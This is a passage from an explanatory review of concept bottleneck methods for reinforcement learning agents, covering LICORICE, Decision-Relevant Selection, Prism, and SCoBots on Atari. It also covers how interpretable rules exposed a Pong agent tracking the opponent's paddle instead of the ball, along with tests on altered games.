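- Position: the distance to each opponent.

A policy with only these concepts cannot use any other information, so Zabounidis and colleagues tried an optional residual layer, a set of unnamed numbers that go to the action selector alongside the concepts. In the two-against-two game, this version had 9 concept values and 23 unnamed numbers. Information could leak through the residual, so they applied whitening, which removes correlations between variables, to keep it from duplicating the concepts. They ran only two rounds of whitening because more made training unstable, so some correlation could remain.

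They call models without a residual "hard" and models with one "soft", a usage unrelated to hard and soft concepts. The version with a residual had only three of the five concepts (Range, Strategy and Target), so comparing the two main models does not separate the effect of the residual from the effect of the missing concepts. A separate test with the same three concepts and no residual allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the share of simulated games that the defenders won.

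| Game | Five concepts, no residual | Three concepts, no residual | Three concepts, with residual | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 83% | 23% | 51% | 19% |
| 3 against 3 | 74% | 27% | 55% | 16% |
| 5 against 5 | 78% | not reported | 32% | 31% |

With an incomplete concept set, the residual roughly doubled the win rate in the two smaller games, but adding the two missing concepts helped much more. The gain from the residual was also unreliable. Each figure in the main comparison averages two training runs, and in the two-against-two game the standard deviation was 35 percentage points for the model with a residual and 1 point for the five-concept model.

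The ordinary network did badly even though nothing restricted what information it could use. The other models probably did better because they also learned from the concept labels what matters in the game. Zabounidis and colleagues did not train an ordinary network to predict the same concepts as a side task, so their results don't separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of the bottleneck.

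The two-against-two policies then ran on real robots without further training. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the concept predictions became much less accurate. The five-concept policy won 25% of its 20 games, but 95% when a program corrected every concept at every step. The policy with a residual won 10%, and none with its three concepts corrected. The ordinary network won 35% by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did.

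Another test suggests that the missing concepts, rather than the residual, made these interventions ineffective. When the program corrected only Range, Strategy and Target in the policy *without* a residual, that policy won 20%. When the program corrected only Orientation and Position, the policy won 80%. These two concepts mattered most on the real robots, but the policy with a residual did not name them, so nobody could correct them. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that a larger residual makes a policy harder to interpret and correct, but they left testing this for future work.

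Correcting more concepts did not always help. Correcting everything except Strategy gave a 60% win rate, lower than correcting only Orientation and Position. The difference was four wins, with 20 games per condition, and could be chance. But a policy that has adapted to certain combinations of errors may do worse when a person fixes only some of them.

### Why labels are harder to get than in classification

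Koh and colleagues could label their bird photographs once, because the photographs did not change during training. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, and the data change as it improves. An agent that moves at random in a maze with a locked door may never find the key, so its early experience contains few open doors. Spending the whole labelling budget at that stage teaches the encoder little about the situations a competent agent will meet.

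Much of the data is also repetitive, since consecutive video game frames are nearly identical. Labelling every frame wastes effort, but the joint loss given above needs a label for every step the agent trains on. These labels may be free in a simulator, but on a real road a person would have to label millions of moments, or a builder would have to pay for an automated labeller.

### LICORICE and its label budgets

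Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*, propose an algorithm that alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. It divides the labelling budget equally among several rounds, from two in the simplest games to five in the Atari games. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps a random 2% to 10% of the situations it meets. This spreads the sample out over time. The algorithm collects 4 to 10 times as many situations as it can afford to label.
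2. Five separate concept models train on the labels collected so far.
3. The algorithm requests labels for the situations on which the five models disagree most, then retrains them and repeats until the round's budget runs out.
4. The policy's own concept encoder trains on all the labels.
5. The encoder freezes, and the predictor learns to act by ordinary reinforcement learning.

For a concept with discrete values, the disagreement among $N$ models is the share of them that did not pick the most popular value:

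$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\tilde g_i(s) = c\big],$$

where $\tilde g_i(s)$ is the prediction of model $i$ and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If three of the five models place a ball in row 40, one in row 41 and one in row 45, the score is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. For continuous concepts, the algorithm uses the variance of the predictions.

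LICORICE leaves less room for leakage than joint training does. The encoder learns only from concept labels, so the reward can't change its outputs directly. For each discrete concept, the encoder passes on only the most probable value, which makes the concept hard. However, Ye and colleagues did not measure leakage.

The LICORICE experiments used five games with image input: PixelCartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), DoorKey (finding a key to open a door), DynamicObstacles (avoiding moving balls), and the Atari games Boxing and Pong. They compared LICORICE with joint training on unlimited labels, and with three simpler ways of using the same limited number of labels, such as labelling random moments. The table gives average returns (total reward per game) as a percentage of what an agent achieved with the true concept values. For Pong, 0% is the score of a random player.

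| Game | LICORICE labels | LICORICE return | Best simpler method | Joint training labels | Joint training return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 100% | 36% | 4 million | 100% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 89% | 4 million | 100% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 99% | 1 million | 97% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 96% | 15 million | 100% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 98% | 10 million | 100% |

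Each "label" covers every concept in a situation. Pong has seven concepts, so 5,000 labels contain 35,000 individual values. That is still a tiny fraction of what joint training used, but it takes a person more work than labeling 5,000 single values.

Each part of the algorithm mattered in at least one game. With only one round, the return fell to 53% in PixelCartPole. Without randomly spaced samples, it fell to 78% in DoorKey. Without choosing labels by disagreement, it fell to 58% in DynamicObstacles, though results there varied widely between runs.

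Ye and colleagues took the "human" labels from the games' source code or from reverse-engineered memory rather than from people, so the labels were almost free of error. With GPT-4o as the labeller, LICORICE reached 83% of the maximum return in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25% in the other three games. GPT-4o had particular trouble with quantities such as velocity, which require comparing several frames. Newer models may do better.

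The Pong results also show that a policy can earn a high return with inaccurate concepts. With only 1,000 labels, LICORICE reached 99% of the maximum return while 65% of its concept values were wrong. Part of this error is harmless, because each Pong concept has between 88 and 704 possible values and only an exact match counts, so a ball position one pixel off is scored the same as one across the screen. But the predictor learns from the encoder's actual outputs and can adapt to consistently wrong values. The agent would then play well while its "ball velocity" misled a person reading it. Labels from GPT-4o led to a similar error rate, 71%, but only 13% of the maximum return, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to how well a policy plays.

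Ye and colleagues also tested interventions in every game except Pong. They added errors to the concept predictions, for example by changing each discrete value at random with a probability of 20%, and then restored the true values one concept at a time. The errors lowered returns, and restoring the true values raised them. This shows that the policies respond sensibly to corrected values, but a real encoder's mistakes may be less random and harder for a person to notice.

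### Choosing concepts by the decisions they affect

LICORICE starts with a predefined list of concepts. Raman and colleagues try to automate the choice of concepts with Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), which searches a large bank for a few that distinguish situations needing different actions.

One of their examples has four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4, where an agent can stay or move one step either way. Positions 1 and 3 pay a reward of 1 at every step, and positions 2 and 4 pay nothing. If the only concept is "the number is even", the agent can learn to stay on odd positions and move off even ones, and it earns 9.5 on average. If the only concept is "the number is divisible by 3", positions 1, 2 and 4 look the same. The agent then has to leave position 1, where it should stay, and earns 9.1. (These totals fit a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each reward counts 90% as much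 as one received a step earlier.)

To find such concepts in larger problems, DRS uses action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy. The distance between two situations is the largest gap between their values for any action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \big|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\big|.$$

DRS searches for the $k$ concepts that leave the smallest total distance between situations that look the same. It also requires the concepts to distinguish at least 75% of the pairs of situations whose best actions differ, and relaxes this requirement if no set of concepts meets it.

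Let $\epsilon$ be the largest distance between any two situations that the chosen concepts merge, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Raman and colleagues apply a known theorem to bound the loss from using only those concepts:

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\text{concepts}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The best concept policy loses at most a fixed multiple of the largest difference in action values between situations that the concepts merge. The loss must therefore be small if the concepts merge only situations with nearly equal action values, but merging even one pair with very different values makes the guarantee weak.

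However, this multiple is 20,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice. If the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, the highest possible value is 100, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows a loss of 200 and the bound is uninformative. The bound also assumes perfect concept predictions, and Raman and colleagues dropped a constraint required by their optimality proof, because DRS worked better without it. The theory motivates the method, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

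With perfect concept predictions, DRS beat the best alternative selection method by 159% in CartPole, 28% in the maze game MiniGrid, 5% in Boxing and 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing. The alternatives were to choose concepts at random, those that varied most between on and off, or those that best explained differences in action values. DRS did poorly in Pong.

Raman and colleagues then tested interventions by correcting a random half of the chosen concepts. With interventions applied to every method, DRS outperformed the rival selection methods by 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. These leads do not measure how much the interventions helped. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts improved the DRS policy by only 7%, and correcting three quarters improved it by 30%. Most of the 40% lead therefore comes from DRS having better concepts before the interventions.

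The test conditions probably also affected the size of the gains. In all the games except CartPole, Raman and colleagues trained the encoders for one pass through the data instead of 25 so that there would be mistakes to correct. They also passed concepts on as logits to preserve information, and these soft concepts could carry more than their yes-or-no labels.

A deeper limitation is that DRS needs action values from an ordinary, opaque agent before it can choose concepts. If that agent relies on a shortcut, the shortcut will look relevant to its decisions. The bank of 228 Pong concepts includes the position of the opponent's paddle, and DRS has no means of detecting that a builder would not want the agent to rely on it. The seven concepts that Ye and colleagues used for Pong include none about the opponent.

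### Testing whether concepts cause the actions

A policy could predict its concepts correctly and ignore them when it acts. Pravetz (2026) tested this in *Prism*, using Go on a small 7×7 board. Pravetz trained an ordinary agent, froze its encoder and collected the encoder's outputs during play. K-means, an algorithm that groups similar data points, sorted these outputs into 64 clusters. Pravetz then trained a new policy that received only the number of the current cluster.

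Prism calls the clusters concepts, although nobody named them before training and Pravetz did not name them afterwards. A person who reads "cluster 16" therefore learns nothing about the board.

For the causal test, Pravetz took 500 board positions, replaced each position's cluster with five others in turn, and recorded whether the policy chose a different move. It did in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. Pravetz reports a p-value of $8.6 \times 10^{-86}$, which is consistent with a test against a rate of 50%. But if the clusters had no influence, the rate would be 0%. The design already rules out that result for any policy that varies its play, because the policy receives only the cluster number. The useful finding is that changing the cluster usually changes the move.

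Pravetz also replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular cluster was active. Doing this for cluster 16, which covered 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing it for cluster 47, which covered 33.0%, lowered it by only 9.4 points, so how often a cluster appears is a poor guide to how much it affects the win rate.

The choice of opponent weakens these results, since another agent in the study won 98% of its games even though its encoder put every position into the same cluster. The clusters also depended partly on the random starting point of K-means. When Pravetz applied the same method to the Atari game Breakout, the policy's score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, no better than random play. Pravetz attributes this to clusters that grouped similar-looking frames in which the ball was moving differently and the paddle needed to go in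 opposite directions. In the terms of Raman and colleagues, the clusters merged situations that needed different actions.

If changing a concept's value changes the policy's action, the variable matters, but its name may still be wrong. Testing the name requires checking whether the action changes in the way the name implies, and Zabounidis and colleagues came closer to testing this with their defending robots. When they forced the Strategy concept to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side to intercept. When they set Range to indicate that an opponent was close enough to tag, the robots tried to tag much more often. When they forced both defenders to have the same Target, the team won less often. A person could predict each of these results from the concept's name alone.

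## Object-centric agents and the shortcut they exposed in Pong

Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) calculate most of their concepts with fixed formulas, whereas LICORICE and the robot defenders learned to recognise theirs from labelled examples. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built SCoBots for Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (NeurIPS 2024). When the researchers read the rules one SCoBot had learned for Pong, they found it was mostly following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Tests on altered versions of the game showed that ordinary agents were doing the same.

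### From objects to a decision tree

A SCoBot turns the screen into an action in three steps:

$$\pi = \rho \circ \mu \circ \omega.$$

First $\omega$ finds the objects on the screen, then $\mu$ computes relations between them, and finally $\rho$ chooses an action. Together, $\omega$ and $\mu$ form the concept encoder, and $\rho$ is the predictor.

The first step produces a list of objects. For each object, the list gives its class (such as "ball" or "enemy paddle"), its position now and one time step earlier, its height and width, its main colour and, in some games, the direction it faces.

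The second step applies a list of functions to these properties. The functions include the straight-line, horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, the midpoint between them, and an object's speed and velocity. Users can add others. The results are also concepts, and their meaning is unusually secure. For example, "vertical distance between ball and paddle" is one height subtracted from another. An optional link passes the object properties directly to the third step, but these properties also have names. Delfosse and colleagues deliberately left out the kind of unnamed residual path that Zabounidis and colleagues had tried.

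In the third step, a neural network with two layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from the concepts. It trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Even a small network is hard for people to read, so Delfosse and colleagues then convert it into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one concept with a threshold. In the skiing game, for instance, a SCoBot steers right when its signed horizontal distance from the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

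VIPER, an algorithm from 2018, converts the network into a tree by recording the network's choices during play and fitting a tree that reproduces them. When this tree plays, its mistakes lead to situations that the network rarely met, so VIPER records what the network would have done there, adds this to the data and fits another tree. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm. The final tree plays the game, so its tests are the agent's actual computation and not an explanation added afterwards.

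Trees need the relations more than networks do. If a tree receives the ball's height and the paddle's height as separate values, it can't subtract one from the other, so it needs a separate group of tests for each range of paddle heights. With the vertical distance as a concept, a single test is enough. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree agents got worse on six of nine games, while the neural versions got noticeably worse only on Seaquest.

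### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with deep agents, neural networks that choose an action directly from the last four black-and-white frames. They trained every agent on 20 million frames and averaged each result over three training runs.

They tested SCoBots in two forms. An unguided SCoBot receives all the concepts and only the game's own reward. For a guided SCoBot, the researchers first removed the concepts they considered unimportant, and in some games also added rewards of their own. The table gives average game scores, where v4 and v5 are two versions of the Atari test environment.

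| Game | Unguided SCoBot (v5) | Guided SCoBot (v5) | Deep agent (v5) | Deep agent (v4) | Random player | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 52 | 3,035 |
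| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents on all nine games and slightly better on five (Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis). The v5 columns mostly support this, but the v4 column does not, because the same kind of deep agent scored almost five times as much on Asterix and almost 17 times as much on Kangaroo under v4 as under v5.

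Delfosse and colleagues describe their v5 deep agents as "slightly worse" than published results. Their own measure gives a different impression for Kangaroo. It places a random player at 0 and a human at 100:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

On Kangaroo, the deep agent scores 25 under v5 and 444 under v4, while the guided SCoBot scores 134 under v5. The table has no SCoBot scores for v4, so it is unclear whether SCoBots would have improved as much.

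Unlike v4, v5 ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats its previous action. This makes it harder to do well by memorising a sequence of moves, which is why researchers recommend it. The v4 setup clipped rewards during training, reducing large ones to a standard size, while the v5 agents trained without clipping. Clipping often helps neural networks in games whose points come in hundreds, so the weaker v5 scores on Asterix and Kangaroo may be partly due to the lack of clipping.

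The SCoBots also received almost perfect object positions, while the deep agents had to learn to detect the objects from pixels within the same 20 million frames. With this advantage, the SCoBots could have matched the deep agents' scores even if the bottleneck lowered their performance.

Guidance did not always help. On Boxing, it lowered the score from 97.1 to 69.0, below the deep agent's 90.3, probably because the researchers removed the boxers' previous positions along with speed and velocity. The agent could see where the boxers were but not how they were moving, so its concept set was probably no longer complete.

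Some other scores also need careful interpretation. The guided SCoBot scored exactly 0.0 on Tennis in every run. An agent can get that score by never finishing a game, yet it counts as well above human level because the human player lost. On Skiing, the unguided SCoBot and the v5 deep agent have identical reported averages and standard deviations. Either both kinds of agent settled into the same fixed behaviour or one entry is a copying error.

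### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to hit a ball past the other player. The first to 21 points wins, so the final score difference runs from −21 to 21. The obvious strategy is to keep the paddle level with the ball. An unguided SCoBot won by about 17 points on average, so its score gave no reason to suspect that it was using a different strategy.

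For a typical moment of play, Delfosse and colleagues followed the path of tests through the tree to the agent's move and found that the decision was based on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They concluded that the agent was "largely ignoring the ball's position".

The word "largely" matters because the part of a Pong path shown on Delfosse and colleagues' poster summarising the work includes several tests of the vertical distance to the ball as well as one of the distance to the opponent. They explain the move as the player going up because its distance to the opponent is positive. Such a path shows which concepts the agent used, but it is a poor guide to how much each one mattered, which took an experiment to determine.

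Pong's built-in opponent moves its paddle to the height of the ball with a small delay, so an agent that stays level with the opponent will usually be near the ball too. To measure this link, they ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which is 100% when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, was 99.6%. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare only the ordering of the values, were 99.5% and 96.4%.

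These figures come from games against a random player, who rarely returns the ball. In longer rallies against a good player, the opponent sometimes lags behind or misses, so the correlation may be somewhat lower, though it was evidently still high enough for the agents to win.

Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which could make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue. This explanation fits the deep agents, which see the screen, better than the SCoBots, whose object positions came from the game's memory.

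### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether the agents depended on the opponent by using altered versions of Pong. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a framework for making such variations of Atari games. In the NoEnemy version, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In LazyEnemy, it stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. A player who watches the ball should cope with both.

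The agents had trained only on the original game. With the opponent hidden, the unguided SCoBots and the deep agents both fell to the level of random play, and the deep agents could no longer return the ball. Agents trained with DQN, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, failed in the same way, so the problem was not specific to PPO.

The hidden-opponent test removes the cue, but it also shows the agent a Pong screen with one paddle, which it never saw in training, and the agent might fail for that reason alone. LazyEnemy is a cleaner test because every object is still there and only the link between the opponent and the ball changes. Delfosse and colleagues show the effect of these changes in a chart, and a later study, described below, gives LazyEnemy scores for a dozen kinds of agent.

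The result also counts against importance maps, a popular way of explaining neural networks by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a decision. For the Pong agents, the maps highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. This is what one would expect from an agent that aims the ball past its opponent, but it also fits an agent that uses the opponent to find the ball. The map shows where the important pixels are but not how the network uses them, whereas a rule about the distance between the paddles shows both.

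Delfosse and colleagues compare the finding with CoinRun, a platform game in which agents must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When other researchers moved it, the trained agents ignored it and ran to the end. In both games, two goals were indistinguishable during training, and the agents learned the unintended one.

The bottleneck did not prevent the shortcut. The unguided SCoBot had the ball's exact position and its distance from the paddle, but it still learned to rely on the opponent, as the deep agents did. This is unsurprising, since the training reward was the same and the opponent's height predicted success almost as well as the ball's. The bottleneck did make the agent's rule readable, which gave the researchers a specific suspicion to test. They could then check the deep agents for the same fault, although nothing in those agents' computations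 had revealed it.

### Removing the opponent from the list

Delfosse and colleagues call the repair concept pruning. A user can remove objects, their properties, redundant actions, relations such as colour, or particular uses of a relation, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles.

For Pong, they removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new SCoBot, which played both the original game and NoEnemy well. On the original, it scored 17.5, against 17.2 for the unguided agent. It won by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

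Unlike a concept intervention, pruning takes a variable away before training, so the predictor has to learn another strategy.

The repair relied on several conditions that other tasks may not meet. Someone had to decide that the agent should not be watching the opponent, which could not be determined from the tree. The agent also had to be able to play well without information about the opponent. In real table tennis, a player watches the opponent for good reasons, such as aiming at the free side of the table, and an agent without the opponent concept could never learn to do this. Finally, the opponent had its own variables, so deleting them removed the cue. If a neural network had estimated the ball's height from the screen, it might have learned to do so partly from the opponent's paddle, and removing "opponent" from the list would have left that dependence in place.

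Delfosse and colleagues also fixed the problem without removing the opponent, by adding a reward for staying at the same height as the ball. Agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent.

### Rewards written over game concepts

That extra reward is an example of a second form of guidance. If the concepts at time $t$ are $g_1, g_2, \dots$, a person can write a reward as a weighted sum of them:

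$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k.$$

The agent receives this reward in addition to the game's own. The formula resembles the one in CB-RM, except that a person chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ instead of a network learning them from preferences.

Delfosse and colleagues first used this in Pong to speed up learning. A new agent plays almost at random and seldom scores, so it seldom gets any feedback. They estimate how seldom. To beat the opponent, the agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle, 6 pixels in all, and the paddle can be at 156 heights. The opponent still returns about 22% of these shots. The chance of a winning shot per attempt is therefore about

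$$\frac{6}{156} \times 0.78 \approx 0.03,$$

which means about 33 attempts for each point. At around 60 steps per attempt, the agent waits some 2,000 steps for a reward. In their experiment, a random agent needed 2,230 steps on average. With the extra reward for staying level with the ball, a new agent made a winning shot about every 820 steps. (The printed formula gives a reward equal to the distance from the ball, which would teach the opposite. The text describes a reward that grows as the distance shrinks, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign.)

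The Pong agent was misled by a coincidence, but in Kangaroo the problem was the game's own badly designed reward. A mother kangaroo must climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in the long run than making the climb, and the unguided SCoBots learned to punch. One path in their tree ends in a punch when the horizontal distance to a monkey is less than 7.

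Delfosse and colleagues added a reward that they describe as progress towards the joey. With it, the guided SCoBots reached a level-completion score of 100%, while the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots did not complete the level. The reward's code is more specific than that description, because it rewards the kangaroo for moving left on even-numbered floors and right on odd-numbered ones, with a smaller reward for moving up. The experiment shows that named positions make it easy for a programmer to steer an agent, but the programmer had to know the route to the joey and write it into the reward.

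A reward over well-defined concepts can still go wrong, as in the skiing game, where the player skis down a slope and should pass between pairs of flags. The game deducts 3 to 7 points at every step for the time taken but scores the flags only at the end, so an agent can hardly tell which of its thousands of moves earned or lost the flag points. The deep agents and the unguided SCoBots both scored worse than a random player.

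The first extra reward depended on the skier's horizontal distances to the next two flags, so that the agent would learn to ski between them. The agent skied to the gap and stopped there, because it received the reward at every step for being in the right place and no reward for moving on. Every concept in the formula was accurate, but the formula left out the goal of reaching the bottom.

Delfosse and colleagues then added a reward for downhill speed. In the version described in their main text, they also replaced the distance with its change from one step to the next. With these changes, the guided SCoBots scored −6,530, which they describe as reaching human scores. On their own scale, this is 83% of the way from random play to the human player's −4,336, and scores varied widely between runs.

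The readable reward made the mistake easy to diagnose and correct, and a person could also see the skier standing still on the screen.

### Objects read from the game's memory

SCoBots can use any program that finds objects in an image. For the main experiments, Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari, which reads object positions from the simulated game console's memory, rather than a learned vision model. They call OCAtari a "quasi-perfect" extractor and chose it to save computing time.

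Because of this choice, the agent's concept values were almost exactly right, so its strange strategy in Pong can't have come from misjudging where the ball was. Concept leakage is a different failure from relying on the wrong concept, and it couldn't arise in these experiments because they had no learned encoder. The SCoBot results therefore don't show whether the concepts would keep their meanings if a network had to learn them from pixels.

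To approximate an imperfect detector, Delfosse and colleagues trained the neural version of the agent on corrupted object lists. They removed each object with 5% probability and shifted the reported positions by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. The agents learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo.

This is good evidence that the agents don't need exact positions, but random noise is an easy kind of error. Disappearances are independent from frame to frame, and the shifts average out over time. A real detector makes systematic mistakes, such as missing the ball whenever it passes in front of another object. The test also covered the neural agents but not the decision trees, whose sharp thresholds could make them more sensitive to a 3-pixel shift. Delfosse and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents' scores fell when a learned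 detector replaced OCAtari after training.

SCoBots also depend on the game consisting of objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, a list of characters and their positions doesn't describe the walls of the maze. Delfosse and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding concepts for mazes and platforms.

### What happened when the games changed

On their poster for *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues claimed that deep agents struggle with slight changes to a game, while "neurosymbolic" agents, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules as SCoBots do, adapt because they learn explicit skills. A larger study a year later supports only part of this claim.

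In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a preprint presented at two workshops, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) tested about a dozen kinds of agent on 17 Atari games and their variations. The agents trained only on the original games, typically for 200 million frames, then played 30 games on each variation without further training. Most variations either simplify a game or change only its appearance, so an agent that had learned the intended skill should do about as well as before or better.

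Six kinds of agent received objects instead of the ordinary screen. Four of them saw simplified images that mark where the objects are. In one version, "planes", each type of object has its own layer. The "semantic vector" agent received a list of named objects with their positions, sizes and classes from OCAtari, and a neural network chose its actions. It is close to a SCoBot without the relations, the pruning and the tree. The sixth was the SCoBot.

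The table gives scores on the original game and, after the arrow, on the changed game. Each score is an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results so that a few unusual games don't dominate.

| Change to the game | Deep agent (pixels) | Planes | Semantic vector | SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Appearance* | | | | |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
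| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| River Raid: new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,230 → 2,230 |
| *Game play* | | | | |
| Pong: opponent stops after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 7 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,154 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
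| Frostbite: ice floes moved to easier positions | 301 → 9 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Kangaroo: no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 1,800 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 2,013 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: starts on a later level | 7,225 → 357 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |

Colour changes ruined the ordinary deep agent's performance but barely affected the other agents. The semantic vector agent was unaffected by design, since its inputs contain no colours. The same explanation applies to the SCoBot's unchanged scores if it used the pruned concept lists of 2024, which left colour out of every game. In that case, both agents coped with the changes because their builders had removed colour, not because they had learned to ignore it.

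The Pong row is the most informative about shortcuts. The semantic vector agent had a clean list that named the ball, the opponent and its own paddle, but its score fell from 19 to −20, as bad as random play and worse than the deep agent. Giving the agent named objects therefore did not stop it from following the opponent. The SCoBot kept its score, which suggests it was the pruned version without the opponent. (The printed confidence interval for its score on the changed game runs from 15 to −19, presumably a misprint for 19.) The planes agent also did well, although it could see the opponent, so pruning is not the only way to avoid the shortcut.

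One of the six pixel-based agents, IMPALA, also avoided the shortcut. It was trained with a different algorithm, and its Pong score fell from 9 to 6, while the other five lost by 13 points or more. It also scored 35 in Freeway with the cars standing still, against 33 in the original. All six agents had the same game and reward, so the shortcut in Pong is likely but not inevitable. A shortcut that a SCoBot reveals is therefore a good hypothesis about a deep agent, but it still has to be tested on that agent.

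In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. Stopping the traffic made the task trivial, but four of the six pixel-based agents and three of the six object-based ones scored zero or close to it. The SCoBot did better than it had with moving traffic, but it failed along with the others in the remaining tests. It scored nothing in Kangaroo and Seaquest, and it lost most of its points in Bank Heist and Frostbite. In Ms. Pac-Man, its score dropped from 3,620 to 90 on each of three later levels. This may be partly because its representation leaves out walls. An agent that can't represent a maze may learn where to turn in one without learning to find its way in another.

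A lower score does not always mean that an agent has misunderstood the game. Without enemies, Seaquest offers fewer ways to earn points, so even a perfect player might score less. Delfosse and Blüml therefore asked non-experts to play some of the variations. Their average score doubled in Freeway, from 18 to 36, and rose from 460 to 2,431 in Kangaroo and from 1,373 to 7,540 in Frostbite. It fell in Bank Heist (269 to 242) and Ms. Pac-Man (997 to 674), but far less steeply than the agents' scores. The Kangaroo result agrees with what the SCoBot tree showed in 2024. Without the monkeys and other dangers, a person climbs to the joey, while an agent that has learned to punch monkeys has nothing left to do.

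The study also makes the earlier claim of equal performance harder to accept. The SCoBots scored 883 on Asterix, 293 on Seaquest and 0 on Kangaroo, compared with 5,043, 2,411 and 4,050 for the guided SCoBots of 2024. The 2024 agents repeated each action for five frames while the 2025 tests used four, and a tree with fixed thresholds for distance and speed might fail after that change. Some entries may also be wrong, as the SCoBot has the same score and confidence interval in Bowling and Boxing. The study's deep agent reached 8,588 on Asterix and 13,525 on Kangaroo, with the same random repetition of actions that v5 uses. It had a larger network and ten times as much training as the deep agents of 2024, which scored 2,127 and 790. The parity that Delfosse and colleagues reported on those two games seems to hold only for short training runs, before the deep agents have learned to recognize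 what is on the screen.

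## How a concept variable comes to carry more than its label

Concept leakage arises in learned encoders, which the SCoBots did not have. Even when a concept variable predicts its label correctly every time, it can carry information that the label does not contain.

Suppose a picture either contains a certain feature or doesn't, so the concept label $c$ is 1 or 0. The task label $y$ is a coin flip that has nothing to do with the feature but also leaves a trace in the picture. Knowing $c$ is then no help in guessing $y$. Now suppose the encoder produces these soft values:

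| Concept label $c$ | Task label $y$ | Encoder output $\hat c$ | Output rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

After rounding, the concept is always correct. But the encoder is more confident when $y$ is 1, so a predictor that receives the soft value can recover the coin flip $y$ exactly. A person reading the concept values would notice only that the model is more confident about some pictures than others.

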